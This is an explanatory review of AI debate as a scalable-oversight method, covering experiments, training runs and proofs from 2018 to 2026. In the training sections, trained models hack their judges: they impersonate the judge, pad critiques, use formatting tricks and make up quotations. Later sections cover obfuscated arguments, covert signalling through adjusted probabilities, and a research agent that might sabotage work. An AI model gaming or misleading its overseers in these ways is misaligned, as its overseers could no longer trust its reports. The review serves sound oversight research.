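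*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, July 2024) tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of varying strength as judges. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, while the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, hid nothing. The paper compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. Beating the judge alone is the harder test, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can easily do more harm than good.

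Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text worked better still. When nothing was hidden, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging copies of itself. So a good part of the success on QuALITY probably came from debaters finding the right passages for a judge that couldn't see the full text.

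Kenton and colleagues had a more favourable result for debate when they let the stronger model choose its own answer. With a lone consultant, the judge was about as likely to agree when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters in training because approving one teaches the model to repeat it.

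Despite the mixed results, the DeepMind team wrote that they "remain optimistic" about debate, because they hadn't trained the debaters and because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. But they saw it as a mildly negative sign that choosing the most persuasive of several arguments, a rough stand-in for training, didn't help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) suggests why results vary so much when nothing is hidden from the judge. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions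 from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but a developer could test whether the critic has this advantage before relying on debate.

Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025. In Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

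### Training on the verdict

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge answer a question, but the 2018 proposal was to use it to train models. A judge may be accurate when models are following an instruction to argue, but still fail once a model has had thousands of attempts to learn which mistakes the judge makes. Winning approval by exploiting these mistakes rather than by being right is called judge hacking.

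In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories. Unlike Radhakrishnan, they kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the debaters were trained, but did not rise when consultants were trained to be persuasive.

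After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and arguments that persuaded the judge they trained with often failed to persuade a different one. This suggests that training against an opponent discourages superficial tricks.

Refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had relied on, seemed to add almost nothing to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 68% with a single consultant, but 75% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. Most of the benefit came from reading arguments for both sides. Arnesen and colleagues called the effect small but significant and advised caution, given debate's mixed record.

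The most important training result so far came in August 2026 from DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, whose work includes the 2024 study. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

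In the debate version, the model writes a solution as Alice and criticises it as Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The team compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training her on the true answers. They otherwise used the true answers only to measure progress.

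With an AI judge and no critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. It reached 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the true answers.

After the peak, Alice's rewards kept rising without a critic, but her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. With debate, her accuracy levelled off and didn't fall. These later results matter more because a developer can't see when accuracy peaks on a task with no known answers, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is very useful.

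### Judge hacking by the critic

Debate stopped Alice from hacking the judge only after the team limited the length of Bob's critiques to stop him from doing the same. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whatever the quality of the solution. The team then capped the visible critique at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over, though he could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

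Even with the cap, Bob used tricks such as quibbling about the wording of problems and writing in bold type and capital letters. When the team weakened the judge further, he made up quotations. Instructing him to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting them. In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, but he learned very slowly. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones himself, so the problem was probably that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

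In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that he may lie as long as Alice's first answer is correct, because users will see only that answer. This is a departure from 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would end up telling the truth. The new goal is easier to achieve, but it leaves the judge to sort good objections from bad ones.

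The team calls its results "a positive update on the feasibility of debate", which strengthens the optimism of 2024. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's models to judge the training of their successors, and they want debate to catch mistakes that would otherwise teach those successors to cheat. They most want it to work on tasks with no clear right answer, such as open-ended research. The experiment doesn't yet support this use, because it tested debate on competition mathematics, where the judge can often work out the answer itself.

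### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) gives some reason to doubt AI judges in particular. In the study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with no text hidden. The experiments involved 507 people, and about half the judges in each one started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, while consultancy produced no gain.

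Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped by about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. When instructed to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong slightly more often after reading a debate than before.

The contrast in the title is too strong. GPT-5.2 did correct itself, and the AI judges mostly started with far more right answers than the people, so they had less room to improve. The people also finished only slightly above chance, far below the 88% in the hidden-story debates. By contrast, the earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for both human and AI judges, and that AI judges given human personas were more accurate than people, at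 up to 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way to help people supervise AI, and that fully automated training with AI judges is a concern. Their experiment involved no training, so it doesn't contradict DeepMind's result. But it shows that a judge's response to debate depends heavily on which model is judging, and DeepMind's main experiment used only one judge model.

### Use by laboratories

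No leading laboratory appears to have reported using debate to train a model it has released. Bowman said in 2023 that he did not expect debate to become a widely used product. He saw it as a last resort in which a small group of highly trained judges would check safety or check that cheaper methods work.

DeepMind's team describes its 2026 result as an early step and plans to continue. Debate is also harder to adopt because it slows training. The model took longer to reach its best accuracy because half of each training batch went to the critic and the team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable.

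## New theory, and whether it answers the 2020 problem

Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, a theorist at Google DeepMind, responded to the obfuscated-arguments problem by looking for better debate rules rather than abandoning debate. They wanted debate protocols to come with proofs that hold under stated assumptions, as the security proofs of cryptographic protocols do. The proof has to show that honest answers can win (completeness) and that dishonest answers cannot (soundness). It also has to hold for debaters with limited computing power, since obfuscated arguments exploit that limit.

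### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a version in which the honest debater needs little more computation than doing the task requires.

They treat a task as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. Their follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer has to find the studies, throw out any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. People have to judge which flaws are clear, so checking the whole review would take experts a long time. A debate takes much less:

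1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where the instructions call for a judgement, she predicts what a human expert would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a human at most one question.

If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power, because every step is written out and Bob can redo each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for questions on which people's answers vary. In that version, Alice predicts probabilities, and the judge checks a disputed one against a fixed number of human answers.

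In this setting, lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge, which is close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano accepted in 2020. If a model has learned a shortcut to the answer, the written argument could be as long as the model's training data.

The obvious remedy is for Alice to write a short argument in steps that only a model can judge, and to expand only the step that Bob disputes. This brings the 2020 problem back, because Bob may not know which step to dispute. The follow-up post explores letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. If she says that a huge number has no factor in some range, Bob can multiply two primes he chooses and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can expose a bluff. But for some kinds of problem,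 nobody can efficiently make up test questions with known answers, and the post offers no general solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work in their slides for a 2024 conference.

### Prover-estimator debate

By 2025 Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. That June, he and his former DeepMind colleagues published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a protocol aimed directly at the 2020 problem. One debater, Alice the prover, makes the argument, and the other, Bob the estimator, only gives probabilities.

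1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. He can also say how they are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. These imply a new probability for the subclaim. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the change, and if it has moved the other way, she loses.
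6. In the last round a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum, and the stakes rise with each round. In earlier versions of debate, Bob lost if he couldn't say where Alice's argument went wrong. In this version, Alice has to say where Bob's probabilities are wrong, so he can win just by being unsure about the right parts of her argument.

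Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so he still rejects the conclusion with certainty. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average. She could profit on average only if she knew something about the error's location that Bob's probabilities didn't reflect.

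Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some version of Bob with computing power comparable to hers can give probabilities that, on average over the questions, she can't tell from the truth. They start with a Bob who guesses blindly. Whenever Alice has a way to tell his guesses from the truth, they use it to correct them, and they show that he needs only a limited number of corrections.

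This proves that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, since the corrections depend on the true answers. The bound on the computation he needs also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only for small splits. Irving told a reader that Bob must also know what Alice knows. That is plausible if both are copies of one model, but not if Alice is stronger.

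### Why honest answers need stable arguments

Because Bob is allowed to be unsure, he can attack a true conclusion by casting a little doubt on every part of an honest Alice's argument. Alice can beat this tactic only if her argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 studies support it, Bob can deny the conclusion only by claiming that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly, he has to give each study about a 26% chance of being wrong, so Alice can win a substantial reward by showing that any one of them is right. If only 50 studies support the drug, Bob needs just one of them to be wrong. He can give each a 2% chance of being wrong and still reject the conclusion with certainty. Alice then gains almost nothing by showing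 that a study is right, because Bob already gave it a 98% chance of being right.

Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probability of each part can change the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. Here *ρ* is about 4 when 66 studies are favourable, and it rises to 50 when only 50 studies are. A proof that needs every step to be correct is very unstable, because its *ρ* equals the number of steps.

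If a true answer has no stable argument, an honest Alice may lose, and the debate is then no use. But Alice still can't gain by being dishonest, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They didn't know how often real questions meet that condition.

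The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined as authors for the July 2026 revision found and fixed the error.

### Barnes's reply

Barnes wrote in the comments on the post that she was really impressed by the technical work, and that defining the problem precisely enough to prove something meaningful was a big accomplishment. But she didn't think the work should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts, and noted that the authors had said something similar. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it, but the 2026 revision kept the same title.

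Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving at AISI, asked her to explain. He thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realised that it threatened only completeness. He also wondered whether she thought the proof that a good Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always seen the 2020 problem as one of completeness. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard, as she had put it in 2020, to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples.

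In Barnes's RSA-2048 example, the honest proof that the number has factors and the dishonest argument that it has none both fail if a single part is false. Both are therefore unstable, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the honest debater wins. Barnes thought the important difference was that the debaters can use mathematical concepts to check quickly whether a step in the proof is right, but have no similar way to tell where the factors are. She hoped for a protocol that could detect this difference and so accept some long, unstable arguments. Such a protocol still wouldn't solve ELK, because a model may have knowledge it has no human-understandable argument for. She also hoped that obfuscated arguments would rarely come up in practice.

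Barnes is right that the protocol doesn't recover the honest arguments she feared losing. But in theory it makes obfuscation a losing strategy, which matters if the main fear is that training will reward obfuscation.

Barnes and the protocol's defenders agreed that experiments should meet a higher standard. She was less excited about pure theory than about making debate work in practice, and wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted researchers to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing such a margin takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point about high standards to Pfau. He thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments,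 and AISI hoped to support more trials with people and build datasets to test for the problem.

Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural. This would test the kind of judgement needed to give research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

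Irving also worried about systematic human error. When a reader asked what would happen if judges always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable, he called this a big issue. Debate is meant to be a quick way to reach the verdict people would give after exploring every branch of an argument, so if that verdict would be wrong, even a perfect protocol gives the wrong answer. He was particularly concerned about using debate to oversee automated safety research, because people want to believe that new safety schemes will work.

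### AISI's safety case and the Alignment Project

AISI's new alignment team published a research agenda in May 2025. The team organises its work around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau said that existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight even if models are not trying to deceive anyone.

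Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. The argument needs six conditions:

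- The model must not avoid winning strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them.
- Obfuscated arguments must not be a winning strategy.
- The arguments must be stable enough for the protocol to give useful answers.
- Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, must be free of large systematic errors.
- The stakes must be low, in the sense that a few bad actions can't do serious damage.
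- Training must continue while the system is in use, so that its behaviour doesn't drift.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet make a strong case on this basis. They didn't know how to guarantee that a model had explored its options properly, and they had no evidence of stability. They expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest conditions to meet. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a dishonest debater could again use one term in two senses, as in the iceberg debate of 2019. Buhl and colleagues hoped a later protocol would combine cross-examination with the protection prover-estimator debate provides.

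AISI also tried to bring in experts from other fields. In August 2025, Irving announced the Alignment Project, whose research areas included complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. AISI's alignment team ran it with £30 million, according to Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving, Pfau and others founded in 2026.

### Tests and theory in 2026

The first attempt to train language models with the full prover-estimator protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers, with rewards that matched the theory. The models consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning and instead either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

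The failed implementation doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers what happens once training reaches an equilibrium, not whether it reaches one. It is evidence against the protocol working in practice, though it doesn't show that every other implementation would fail. DeepMind's successful training run in 2026 used a much simpler game. The founders of Resolution wrote that debate is no use if training can't reach its equilibria in practice, however safe they are.

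Irving didn't claim that the new theory solved the 2020 problem of obfuscated arguments. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought any method of scalable oversight could run into it once models become much more capable than people.

Brown-Cohen and three colleagues also published a simpler protocol for stable arguments in 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so a random choice finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If the argument has three levels like this, one debate exposes the lie about one time in 64,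 and about 300 debates would expose it 99% of the time, while checking the full tree would mean judging 970,299 claims.

The new protocol works on each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they relate to one another. This supports Barnes's objection, because all previous debate theory had made the black-box assumption, and cleverer rules can't make long, unstable arguments easy to check under it. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists must drop the assumption to go further. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead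 removes the opponent, leaving a single prover to convince the judge.

Even a protocol that always produces the right verdict may let a debater influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so she can adjust her reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated question and still win. Each round conveys little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for a persistent bias across rounds reduces how much she can convey. The result comes from a mathematical model and doesn't show that people would be misled. Still, Buhl and colleagues had a similar worry, that their research agent could write a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading.

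Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question the comparison with PSPACE that first made debate look powerful. They argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in that class, and that its advantage over people will probably come from what it has learned about the world. Christiano made a related point in 2021, using the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example. The criticism applies most directly to the 2018 argument, since the newer protocols deal with problems whose answers have checkable proofs. But those protocols also leave largely open how debaters learn what the judge will accept.

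Lechner and colleagues therefore study debaters who don't initially know how the judge decides and learn only from the verdicts. They construct cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find cases in which a few wrong verdicts cause several times as many wrong answers, whereas a learner trained on ordinary labelled data can end up with an error rate close to the share of wrong labels. These are worst cases, and DeepMind's model did improve with a fallible judge, but the results suggest Irving was right to worry about human error.
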